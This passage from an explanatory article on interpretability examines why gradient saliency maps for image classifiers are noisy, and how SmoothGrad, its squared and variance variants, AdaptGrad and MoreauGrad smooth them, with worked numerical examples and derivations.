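# SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad: smoothing gradient saliency maps, and what it does to their sparsity and fidelity

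## Why are gradient saliency maps noisy, and what would a faithful one be?

A saliency map gives every input feature of a model an importance value for one prediction. For an image classifier the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heat map. Researchers use these maps to learn why a network misclassified an image, or what in a medical scan goes with a diagnosis. The simplest kind comes from the gradient of the network's output, and it tends to look like television static, with bright specks on object and background alike. Two methods are meant to reduce these specks by smoothing. SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the map over copies of the image with random noise added. MoreauGrad (Zhang and Farnia, 2023) takes the gradient of a smoothed version of the network's score and can set most of the map to exactly zero. Whether either one improves the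 map depends on where the specks come from and what the map is supposed to be faithful to.

### From a class score to a saliency map

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The class score S(x) is the score for one class as a function of the image x. It is the value before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

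Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient maps to deep image classifiers, starting from the case of a linear score. For example, an image of three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, might have the score S(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃. The weights 3, 2 and 0.1 measure how much each pixel matters, so brightening the first by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it is approximately linear, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. These derivatives make up the raw gradient, which can be computed in one backward pass through the network. To make a map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. Dropping the sign makes sense for photographs because, as Smilkov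 and colleagues point out, a ball gives a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background.

The trouble starts with the units that most image networks consist of. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes its input on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Add one such unit to the example:

S(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 4·ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1)

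At the image (0.6, 0.5, 0.49), the last two pixels sum to 0.99, so the unit is off and the gradient is still (3, 2, 0.1). Brightening the third pixel by 0.02 switches the unit on and changes the gradient to (3, 6, 4.1). The score rises only from 2.849 to 2.891, but the third pixel goes from nearly irrelevant to more important than the first.

A ReLU network divides input space into regions. Its score is exactly linear inside each region, and the gradient jumps at the boundaries, or kinks, between them. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, counted these regions in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A straight line from the origin through a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had neurons. The distance from a random input to the nearest kink was roughly 0.4 to 1.5 divided by the number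 of neurons, which would be about 0.002 to 0.008 for a network with 192 neurons. These results do not show how far the gradient jumps at each kink.

### Where the specks come from

Smilkov and colleagues considered two possible explanations for the noise. The first is that pixels scattered seemingly at random across the image may be central to how the network decides, in which case the map is accurate but hard to read. The second is that the derivative may fluctuate sharply at scales too small to be meaningful, so a map computed at one exact input depends mostly on where that input happens to fall among the fluctuations.

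They supported the fluctuation explanation with a demonstration. They chose an image x and one of its pixels, drew a single sample ε of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, and moved in a straight line from x to x + ε. Along the way they plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values, each as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient to make sure that any swings were not negligible. The three derivatives swung widely, even though the images at the two ends look the same to a human and the network classified every image on the path correctly.

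A step of 0.01 in every pixel value puts the two images a straight-line distance of about 5 apart, because an input to Inception v3, the network they used for photographs, has about 268,000 values (299 by 299 pixels in three colours). If the kinks in that network are anywhere near as close together as in Hanin and Rolnick's small networks, the path between the images crosses a great many of them.

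Still, the plot covers one pixel in one image along one random direction, and Smilkov and colleagues called their account a conjecture. They allowed that smoothing might help for another reason, such as noise acting differently on different textures. The plot also shows only that the derivative fluctuates, not that the fluctuation is meaningless. A network that relied on fine patterns invisible to people could well produce the same plot.

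Networks do rely on such patterns, at least in part. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel of medical training images by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, so that a trained classifier would assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class. They relabelled each image with that wrong class and trained a new network on these images. To a specialist, the images would look the same as before and the labels would look absurd. Only the faint, noise-like pattern still matched the labels. Yet on unaltered test images with the correct labels, the new network reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. Mouton and colleagues also show an ordinary network's gradient map for a kidney scan, which looks almost like noise. These results don't prove that the specks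 in any particular map are those patterns, but they do mean that we can't conclude a map carries no information just because it looks random.

On the other side, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested gradient maps on pixels that were uninformative by construction. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 patch of random values, and trained a network on these images. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient maps were still non-zero on the patch, including the inner part where the first layer's filters don't overlap the real picture. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful, and that standard networks fail to filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. They added that not all noise need be of this kind.

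"Untruthful" is a debatable word for this result. If the derivative at a patch pixel is not zero, changing that pixel does change the score, so the map is right about the function. But the score's sensitivity to a pixel doesn't show that the pixel gives the network information about the class.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, give a more recent explanation of why sensitivity and influence differ so much. They treat the score as a sum of slow and fast waves in a pixel's brightness. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so a ripple of 0.001·sin(1000x) has a slope of up to 1, while a steady trend of 0.5x has a slope of 0.5. The ripple can therefore have the larger gradient even though it never moves the score by more than 0.002, while the trend moves it by 0.5 over the full range of brightness.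 On this view, a raw gradient exaggerates fast components of the score, whatever their cause. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, likewise treat high-frequency content in gradient maps as an artefact, and report that filtering it out consistently improves the maps.

The amount of noise depends on the network. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares versions of ResNet50 and finds noisy maps after ordinary training but sparse ones after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. So the noise cannot come from differentiation alone. The evidence seems to fit a mixture of the two original explanations better than either one, but nobody has a way to tell which explanation applies to which specks in a given map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still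 calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or results from a limitation of the method.

The raw gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters, and smoothing over tiny distances does not obviously fix this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image and multiplies by the difference between the two, so that the values add up to the change in score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead uses the network's last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the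 class score and sums the weighted maps into a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks.

### What one might want from a map

A function is smooth here if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most some constant times d. The three-pixel score is not smooth, because its gradient jumps by (0, 4, 4), a length of about 5.7, at the kink, however short the step that crosses it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore measure the largest change in the map within a fixed radius of the input, which stays finite even for ReLU networks. They also note that a map that is the same for every image gets a perfect score on this measure but is worthless.

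In a sparse map, most values are exactly zero, so the viewer has only a few pixels to consider. A stable method gives similar maps for the same image after someone retrains the network on other data from the same source, or from another random start. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, argue that stability matters most to someone who wants to discover a fact about the world, such as which part of an eye scan relates to anaemia, since that fact should not depend on the particular training run. Someone debugging one network, by contrast, wants to see that network's quirks.

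A saliency map can be smooth, sparse and stable and still misrepresent the model. A faithful map should not, but papers use "fidelity" and its synonym "faithfulness" to mean at least three different things.

Ye and Farnia define fidelity as closeness to the raw gradient. Their fidelity error is the distance between the same model's smoothed and unsmoothed maps, in the worst case over training sets and images. Under this standard, which may be called gradient fidelity, the raw gradient is perfect by definition and every visible effect of smoothing is a loss. The standard is useful for measuring how much a method has changed the map, but using it to judge faithfulness assumes that the specks in the raw map were worth keeping.

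Yeh and colleagues ask whether the map predicts how the score changes. Choose a set of changes I to the image, multiply each by the map φ to get a predicted change in score, and compare that with the real one. The average squared error is the infidelity:

INFD = E[(Iᵀφ − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²]

Which map is most faithful depends on the choice of I. Yeh and colleagues proved that the raw gradient is the best map when the changes affect one pixel at a time and shrink towards zero. For larger changes, another map may be better.

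Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, judge a saliency map by how it ranks pixels. A good map puts the pixels that the model relies on at the top, so deleting those pixels should hurt accuracy more than deleting others. Their test deletes the top-ranked pixels from all images, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy falls. They had to build such a test because we don't already know which pixels matter to the model, so there is no ground truth to check the map against.

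The three-pixel example shows how these differ. At (0.6, 0.5, 0.49) the raw gradient is (3, 2, 0.1). Suppose a smoothing method averages the gradients on the two sides of the kink and returns (3, 4, 2.1).

| Check | Raw gradient (3, 2, 0.1) | Averaged map (3, 4, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the raw gradient | 0 | about 2.8 |
| Predicted rise in score if the third pixel brightens by 0.02 (true value 0.042) | 0.002 | 0.042 |
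| Fall in score after blacking out the top-ranked pixel | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The averaged map predicts the small change exactly, because half of that change happens on each side of the kink. It is also far from the raw gradient, and it ranks the second pixel above the first, although the first contributes more. With other numbers, the ranking could be reversed.

Real measurements of SmoothGrad split in much the same way. Ye and Farnia found that it moves away from the raw gradient as the noise grows. Yeh and colleagues found that it lowers infidelity, while Hooker and colleagues found that its original form ranks pixels worse than a single gradient does. These findings are compatible because they concern different properties.

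The conflict also arises outside smoothing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that infidelity and two widely used deletion measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One deletion measure tests whether the prediction holds when only the selected features are kept, and the other tests whether it falls when they are removed. Shanklin and colleagues consider faithfulness incompletely specified until someone states what the explanation claims about the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take a similar view of the methods themselves, holding that every way of attributing a prediction to features relies on assumptions. For a gradient map, the narrowest claim is about tiny changes to single pixels, and the raw gradient already satisfies it.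 Anyone who smooths the map is making a claim about larger changes and should specify their size.

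## How does SmoothGrad work, and how much do its settings matter?

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one exact image with the average of the gradients at many slightly different images. The user chooses a class, a noise level σ and a number of copies n. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw n arrays of random noise, each the size of the image. Every value comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
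2. Add each array to the image x to get n noisy copies.
3. For each copy, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The class stays the same even if the network would assign a noisy copy to another one.
4. Average the n gradients pixel by pixel.

In symbols:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The raw gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and SmoothGrad takes n of each. It needs no retraining or change to the network, and a graphics processor can handle many noisy copies at once because they don't depend on each other. Smilkov and colleagues also applied the averaging to Integrated Gradients and to Guided Backprop, which discards negative values at the ReLUs during the backward pass, and found the maps more coherent in both cases. Averaging Integrated Gradients maps with 20 steps each over 50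 noisy copies requires 1,000 gradients.

The three-pixel example, whose image (0.6, 0.5, 0.49) lies just short of the kink, shows what the two settings do. With σ = 0.1, the noise switches the ReLU on in about 47% of the copies, and the average gradient settles near (3, 3.9, 2.0). With σ = 0.002, the noise almost never pushes a copy past the kink, and the average stays at the raw gradient of (3, 2, 0.1). So σ determines which kinks affect the map. Adding copies only makes the estimate of the average more precise. At σ = 0.1, chance typically moves the second and third values by about 0.28 with 50 copies and about 0.07 with 800.

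### The 2017 experiments

Smilkov and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. They expressed the noise level as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They compared maps of five gazelle photographs, with 50 copies each, and judged that 10–20% noise gave the best balance between sharpness and preserving the structure of the image, but that the ideal level depends on the input. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

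In a photograph with brightness values from 0 to 255, the recommended noise has a standard deviation of about 26 to 51, which makes the copies visibly grainy. This is at least ten times the noise in the SmoothGrad paper's demonstration of the fluctuating gradient. The demonstration might justify averaging over invisible changes, but the recommended setting also averages over visible ones. The only argument for that setting is that the maps look better.

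Smilkov and colleagues compared methods by inspecting maps for 200 randomly chosen images. They found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. Guided Backprop gave the sharpest maps but often failed, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they also made a map for each class and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best.

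Smilkov and colleagues made all of these comparisons by eye and ran no quantitative test, because they had no ground truth. Judging by eye favours maps that highlight what a person would look at. If a network recognised gazelles partly by the dry grass around them, an accurate map would highlight the grass and would look worse. The study is decent evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps easier to read, but it provides little evidence about whether they describe the network more accurately.

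Adding random noise to the training images, a common way to reduce overfitting, also produced cleaner gradient maps. For both networks, Smilkov and colleagues compared maps computed with and without noise, after training with and without noise. The effects seemed to add up, and the maps were most coherent when noise was added at both stages.

### From gradients to a picture

A gradient is an array of positive and negative numbers, which have to be converted into colours to make a map. Smilkov and colleagues found that the method of conversion can greatly change how the same gradient looks, and they discuss three choices that can each have this effect.

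One setting is whether to keep the gradient's sign. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class, and dropping the sign loses information. The order of steps also matters in SmoothGrad, because positive and negative gradients from different noisy copies of the image can cancel only if absolute values are taken after averaging.

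Another choice is how to treat outliers. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so a colour scale that runs up to the largest value may leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore capped the values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 299 by 299 pixels, this gives about 900 pixels the same maximum brightness. Readers can still find the highlighted region, but they can't see whether one pixel has a far larger gradient than all the others.

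The most questionable choice is multiplying the saliency map by the input image. The product tends to look simpler and sharper than the map alone, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. And if black has the value 0, the product is 0 at every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, no matter how much the network relies on it.

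There is still a reasonable case for multiplying the gradient by the input, because in a linear model, weight times input is exactly what a feature contributes to the score. For the three-pixel image with the ReLU off, the products are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.049, which add up to the score of 2.849. The product and the gradient measure different things, so researchers should state which one they display. Smilkov and colleagues showed their results both ways.

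### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Two variants use the same noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient, pixel by pixel, before averaging. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. If gᵢ is the gradient at copy i and ḡ is the ordinary SmoothGrad average, then:

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ²

VarGrad = (1/n) · Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

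By the usual formula for a variance, SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. Here are all the maps for the three-pixel example, with σ = 0.1 and enough copies to make chance negligible:

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 9 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The first pixel contributes the most to the score, but VarGrad assigns it zero because its gradient is the same in every noisy copy. In this example, VarGrad measures only the gradient's fluctuations, which SmoothGrad is meant to average out.

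The two variants can still be similar in practice. Hooker and colleagues point out that they coincide when the mean gradient is zero, and report that for many images the mean gradient seems to be much smaller than the mean squared gradient. If so, SmoothGrad-Squared maps consist largely of the fluctuation term. This makes it rather surprising that both variants did far better than ordinary SmoothGrad in Hooker and colleagues' removal test.

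The 2017 paper describes only the plain average, but according to Hooker and colleagues the public SmoothGrad code squared the gradients by default, so papers that name SmoothGrad may have run different methods. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, print the formula for the plain average but note that their program follows the original SmoothGrad code, so readers can't tell from the paper alone which version they used. Squaring also changes how a map looks, because a pixel with three times another's gradient becomes nine times as bright.

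### How much the settings change the map

Bansal and colleagues measured how much SmoothGrad maps depend on n and σ. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each. For every image, they compared the map from 50 copies with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies, keeping σ at 0.15. They compared the maps mainly by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps.

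The average similarity was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, but 0.96 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained versions. This is compatible with the 2017 finding that little changes beyond 50 copies, because that finding was about what people see, and Bansal and colleagues agree that the maps may look stable even when the individual pixel values are not. Fifty copies may be enough to tell whether the network responds to the dog or to the sofa, but probably not to rank single pixels.

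The instability also affected how well the maps located objects. For ResNet-50, the localisation error, which measures how badly a map picks out the main object, averaged 0.26. The error for a single image typically had a standard deviation of 0.11 as the number of copies changed. Averages over a whole dataset hide this variation because increases in error for some images offset decreases for others.

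Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of the noise level σ by comparing maps at σ = 0.2 with maps at 0.1 and 0.3. They report an average rank correlation 2.5 times as high for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary network's must have been about 0.4 or less. Changing σ by 0.1 in either direction therefore reordered most of the pixels, although some of the reordering is probably due to chance, because the number of noisy copies was limited.

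Maps made with 50 and 800 noisy copies differ because of sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 800 copies leave a quarter of the error of 50. Maps made with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 would still differ with infinitely many copies, because the two settings average over different neighbourhoods of the image. No amount of computation will show which σ is right, so a user has to choose it for a reason and report it.

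More worryingly, Bansal and colleagues also warn that smoothing can make two quite different networks look alike. As they increased the number of copies, the SmoothGrad map of the ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the raw gradient map of the adversarially trained one, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on average. In one example, the similarity rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800.

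The warning is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that the smoothed maps are wrong. Any two maps with little speckle tend to score as more similar than a speckled map and a clean one. All four networks also classified every photograph correctly, so they may well have relied on some of the same regions.

### Keeping the noise inside the pixel range

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so adding it can push a pixel's brightness outside the valid range. At a noise level of 20% of the range, a black pixel has a 50% chance of falling below the minimum, and a mid-grey pixel has about a 1% chance of leaving the range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often this happens by making 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at the 20% level. On average, 12.62% of pixels fell outside the range, which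 is a substantial share. Every image had some out-of-range pixels, as expected with around 150,000 values per image.

Zhou and colleagues call the result inherent noise, because it stays in the map however many copies one averages. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = dᵢ / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here dᵢ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level the user sets. At the recommended c = 0.95, the formula divides the distance by about 2.24. A mid-grey pixel gets noise of 22% of the range, a pixel one-tenth of the way up from black gets 4.5%, and a black pixel gets none. For brightness values spread evenly over the range, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the expected share of noisy values outside the range falls from 16.0% to 1.4%.

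In the paper, AdaptGrad's maps show finer detail than SmoothGrad's, such as the facial features of a fox. They also score higher on sparseness, a measure that rises when a few pixels hold most of the map's total. On the network VGG16, the raw gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad slightly lower at 0.533, and AdaptGrad slightly higher at 0.561. The order was the same on Inception v3 and ResNet-50. Two checks on an MNIST network found nothing abnormal in either method.

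It is less clear that out-of-range pixels cause the difference. AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall. With evenly spread brightness, its noise averages about 11% of the range, compared with the 20% that Zhou and colleagues take as SmoothGrad's setting. Some of the extra detail may come from this lower noise, and comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at 10% would help separate the two effects.

The network has an ordinary gradient at out-of-range values, though Zhou and colleagues treat these values as meaningless. A photograph with 20% noise is also unlike the training images, even when every pixel stays in range. Zhou and colleagues concede that AdaptGrad may leave more of the original gradient noise in the map, that c must still be chosen empirically, and that their scores measure the quality of an explanation only indirectly. They do not test whether the network relies on the highlighted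 pixels.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use SmoothGrad, often on something other than the plain gradient of a class score. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* scores how much a training image influenced a prediction on a test image, then differentiates that score with respect to the training image's pixels to show which parts of the image mattered. It smooths the resulting map with SmoothGrad, using 50 copies and noise at 10% of the pixel range, which is close to the 2017 settings. The paper tests noise levels from 0 to 0.5 and up to 100 copies, and recommends 5–20% noise and about 50 copies.

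In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) study which objects a game-playing network relies on as it trains. Their main method passes relevance scores backwards through the layers. They cross-check their key results by repeating them with other methods, including SmoothGrad with 20 copies and σ = 0.1. Because they sum each map over whole objects, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong, errors in single pixels should matter less than in a heat map.

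Noise can't be added directly to words, so for language models SmoothGrad adds it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) studied which words in a story matter when a model's internal activity is used to predict a reader's brain activity. They relied mainly on Integrated Gradients and ran SmoothGrad as one of two alternatives. To limit computation, they averaged Integrated Gradients maps over only five noisy copies, with five steps each. Averaging over five copies leaves about three times the sampling error of averaging over 50.

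The advice to use 10–20% noise doesn't carry over to word embeddings because, unlike pixels, they have no fixed minimum and maximum. An objection similar to the one about out-of-range pixels also applies here, arguably more strongly, because a noisy embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word.

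## What does averaging over noise compute?

As the number of noisy copies grows, the SmoothGrad map converges to one that depends only on the image, the network and the noise level σ. This limit is the exact gradient of a smoothed class score, which is the original score averaged over Gaussian noise added to the image. Much of the theory of SmoothGrad follows from this.

### The gradient of a blurred score

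Let B(x) be the average class score over all noisy versions of the image x:

B(x) = E[S(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

To see how B responds to one pixel, brighten that pixel by a small amount h. Every noisy copy shifts by the same h, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes in the copies' scores. Dividing by h and letting h shrink gives

∇B(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies. The equation holds even if the score S has kinks, because a random copy lands exactly on one with probability zero. But S must not jump. If S were 1 for images the network labels "dog" and 0 for all others, its gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so the average gradient would be zero despite the jump.

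In the three-pixel example with σ = 0.1, the blurred score B is about 3.06, while the actual score S is 2.849. The SmoothGrad map is the gradient of B, which is (3, 3.9, 2.0). The map therefore describes B accurately, but the network uses S to classify images.

The gradient of a single ReLU, max(0, x), steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Smoothing turns this step into a gradual rise. The smoothed gradient is the share of noisy copies of x that are greater than zero, which equals Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

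| x | Raw gradient | Smoothed gradient (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.999 |

Blurring turns the step into a gradual rise but removes the exact zeros to its left. A pixel with zero gradient at the original image usually gets a small non-zero value if its gradient is non-zero in some of the noisy copies, so averaging tends to make a map less sparse.

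The same calculation shows when SmoothGrad corrects a gradient that is zero for a feature that matters. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the smoothed gradient is Φ(−1/σ), which is 0.16 for σ = 1 but only about 10⁻¹¹ for σ = 0.15, because almost no noisy copies of x fall below 1, where the function slopes.

The same reasoning applies to noise that isn't Gaussian. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account that combines mollification, which smooths a function by taking a weighted average over nearby inputs, with Monte Carlo integration, which estimates such an average from random samples. The weighting is called a kernel, and SmoothGrad uses a Gaussian one. The kernel determines which map the average converges to, and the sampling method affects only how fast it converges. The same formula covers NoiseGrad, which perturbs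 the network's weights instead of the image.

Zhou and colleagues also tried four other kernels for smoothing over the image. With all five kernels, the maps picked out the labelled object better than the raw gradient did (localisation of 0.675 to 0.704, compared with 0.641) but were less sparse (sparseness of 0.508 to 0.520, compared with 0.559). The choice of kernel mattered less than whether to smooth at all. Despite the paper's title, its axioms do not single out one kernel or noise level. The account explains what SmoothGrad computes, but not why the blurred score is the right function to explain.

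### Stein's identity and the link to LIME

The smoothed gradient can also be computed without any gradients. Write a noisy copy as z = x + ε, and let p be the density of the noise. Then

B(x) = ∫ S(z) · p(z − x) dz

Now x appears only in the Gaussian density, which is smooth no matter how jagged S is. Differentiating that density with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/σ², or ε/σ². This gives Stein's identity:

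∇B(x) = E[S(x + ε) · ε] / σ²

A pixel gets a large positive value if the copies in which noise brightened it tend to have higher scores. For the ReLU at x = 0 with σ = 1, half of the copies contribute ε² and the others contribute nothing, so the average is 0.5, which agrees with Φ(0).

This form connects SmoothGrad with LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times, fits a simple model to the resulting outputs and uses that model's weights as the explanation. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study C-LIME, a variant that draws the perturbed inputs from a Gaussian around x and fits a linear model by least squares. The slope of a least-squares fit is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, which is also the right-hand side of Stein's identity. So Agarwal and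 colleagues could prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same map in expectation.

SmoothGrad's values are therefore the weights of the linear function that best predicts the scores of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad also has the lowest possible infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues define it, when the changes to the image are Gaussian noise with the same σ. This is not guaranteed for other changes. Even the best linear prediction can be poor. For example, the best linear fit to |x| around x = 0 is a flat line, which predicts none of the variation.

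The result does not apply to standard LIME. Unlike C-LIME, standard LIME gives nearby samples more weight, converts continuous features into categories, and may keep only a few features.

The two methods are equal in expectation but not interchangeable in practice. Agarwal and colleagues tested them on small networks for three problems, including company bankruptcy and online shopping, with at most 15 features. The two maps nearly agreed after about 100 samples. But a linear fit to a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so it needs at least that many samples to have a unique solution. SmoothGrad needs far fewer because each gradient provides a number for every pixel, while each score used in the linear fit is a single number.

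### How fast the smoothed map can change

If the slope of the score is at most L, the raw gradient can still jump by as much as 2L at a kink, from length L in one direction to length L in the opposite direction. Averaging over noise removes these jumps, and Stein's identity limits how fast the smoothed gradient changes.

Apply the identity to the gradient instead of the score. As the image moves in a direction v of length 1, the smoothed gradient changes at the rate

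E[∇S(x + ε) · (v·ε)] / σ²

Each gradient has length at most L. The part of the noise that lies along the movement is v·ε, and its average size is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ. The rate is therefore at most 0.80·L/σ, which is usually rounded up to L/σ, so doubling the noise level halves the bound. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) proves the same bound by measuring how much two Gaussians overlap.

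Published versions of this bound differ. Agarwal and colleagues state L/(2σ), but the function |x| is a counterexample, because its slope is at most 1 and its smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0. Their proof drops a factor of two when measuring the distance between two Gaussians, and restoring it gives L/σ. Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, derive the looser bound L√d/σ, where d is the number of input values, because they use the length of the whole noise vector when only its component along the direction of movement matters. For a 224 by 224 colour image, their bound is 388 times as large as L/σ. Their own method instead smooths the score through its Moreau envelope.

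Even the tight bound is weak for images. Two smoothed gradients can never differ by more than 2L anyway, so the bound is informative only for changes to the image smaller than about 2.5σ. With σ = 0.15 of the pixel range, that is a distance of 0.38, or about a quarter of a grey level per value in an 8-bit image if the change is spread evenly over 150,528 values. For larger changes, the bound does not rule out a completely different map. Actual maps may be much more stable than this worst case, but that has to be measured.

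The bound also applies only to the average over infinitely many noise samples. With 50 fixed noise patterns, the saliency map of a ReLU network still jumps whenever one of the 50 noisy copies of the input crosses a kink in the network's function, though each jump is only a fiftieth as large as it would be without smoothing.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, came to the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image. Odd powers of the noise average to zero. For a score of one variable with slope g(x), this leaves

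E[g(x + ε)] = g(x) + (σ²/2)·g″(x) + (σ⁴/8)·g⁗(x) + …

Seo and colleagues observed that the series consists of the raw gradient plus higher derivatives, and found no term that corresponds to smoothing.

But the higher derivatives are the smoothing. At a peak of g, the second derivative is negative, so the added term lowers the peak. In a trough it is positive and raises the trough. If g is a wave, cos(kx), the whole series can be summed:

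cos(kx) · (1 − k²σ²/2 + k⁴σ⁴/8 − …) = cos(kx) · exp(−k²σ²/2)

Averaging over noise shrinks the wave without changing its shape, and it shrinks faster waves much more. This is what Smilkov and colleagues meant by smoothing. With σ = 0.1, a wave with k = 5 keeps 88% of its height, while one with k = 50 keeps about four millionths of it.

The series also works badly for ReLU networks. Inside a linear region, all higher derivatives of the class score are zero, so the series predicts that SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient at any noise level. For the three-pixel image it would give (3, 2, 0.1) instead of (3, 3.9, 2.0). Seo and colleagues' algebra holds for smooth scores, but their conclusion does not follow from it. They acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth, and reply that networks can approximate any smooth function. However, the series consists of derivatives, which can differ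 greatly between two functions with nearly equal values. A smooth function that closely followed a network's score would have very large higher derivatives near the kinks, so the first few terms of its series may be far from the correct result.

Mehrpanah and colleagues give a better description: SmoothGrad acts as a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies. Differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its height by k, and averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2). The product is largest at k = 1/σ, so changing σ changes which frequencies in the score the map emphasizes.

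### Cancellation, squares and absolute values

Positive and negative gradients can cancel in SmoothGrad. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, as happens for |x| at x = 0. The signed average is 0, but the average of the squares is 1. The difference is the variance, as expanding the formula for VarGrad shows:

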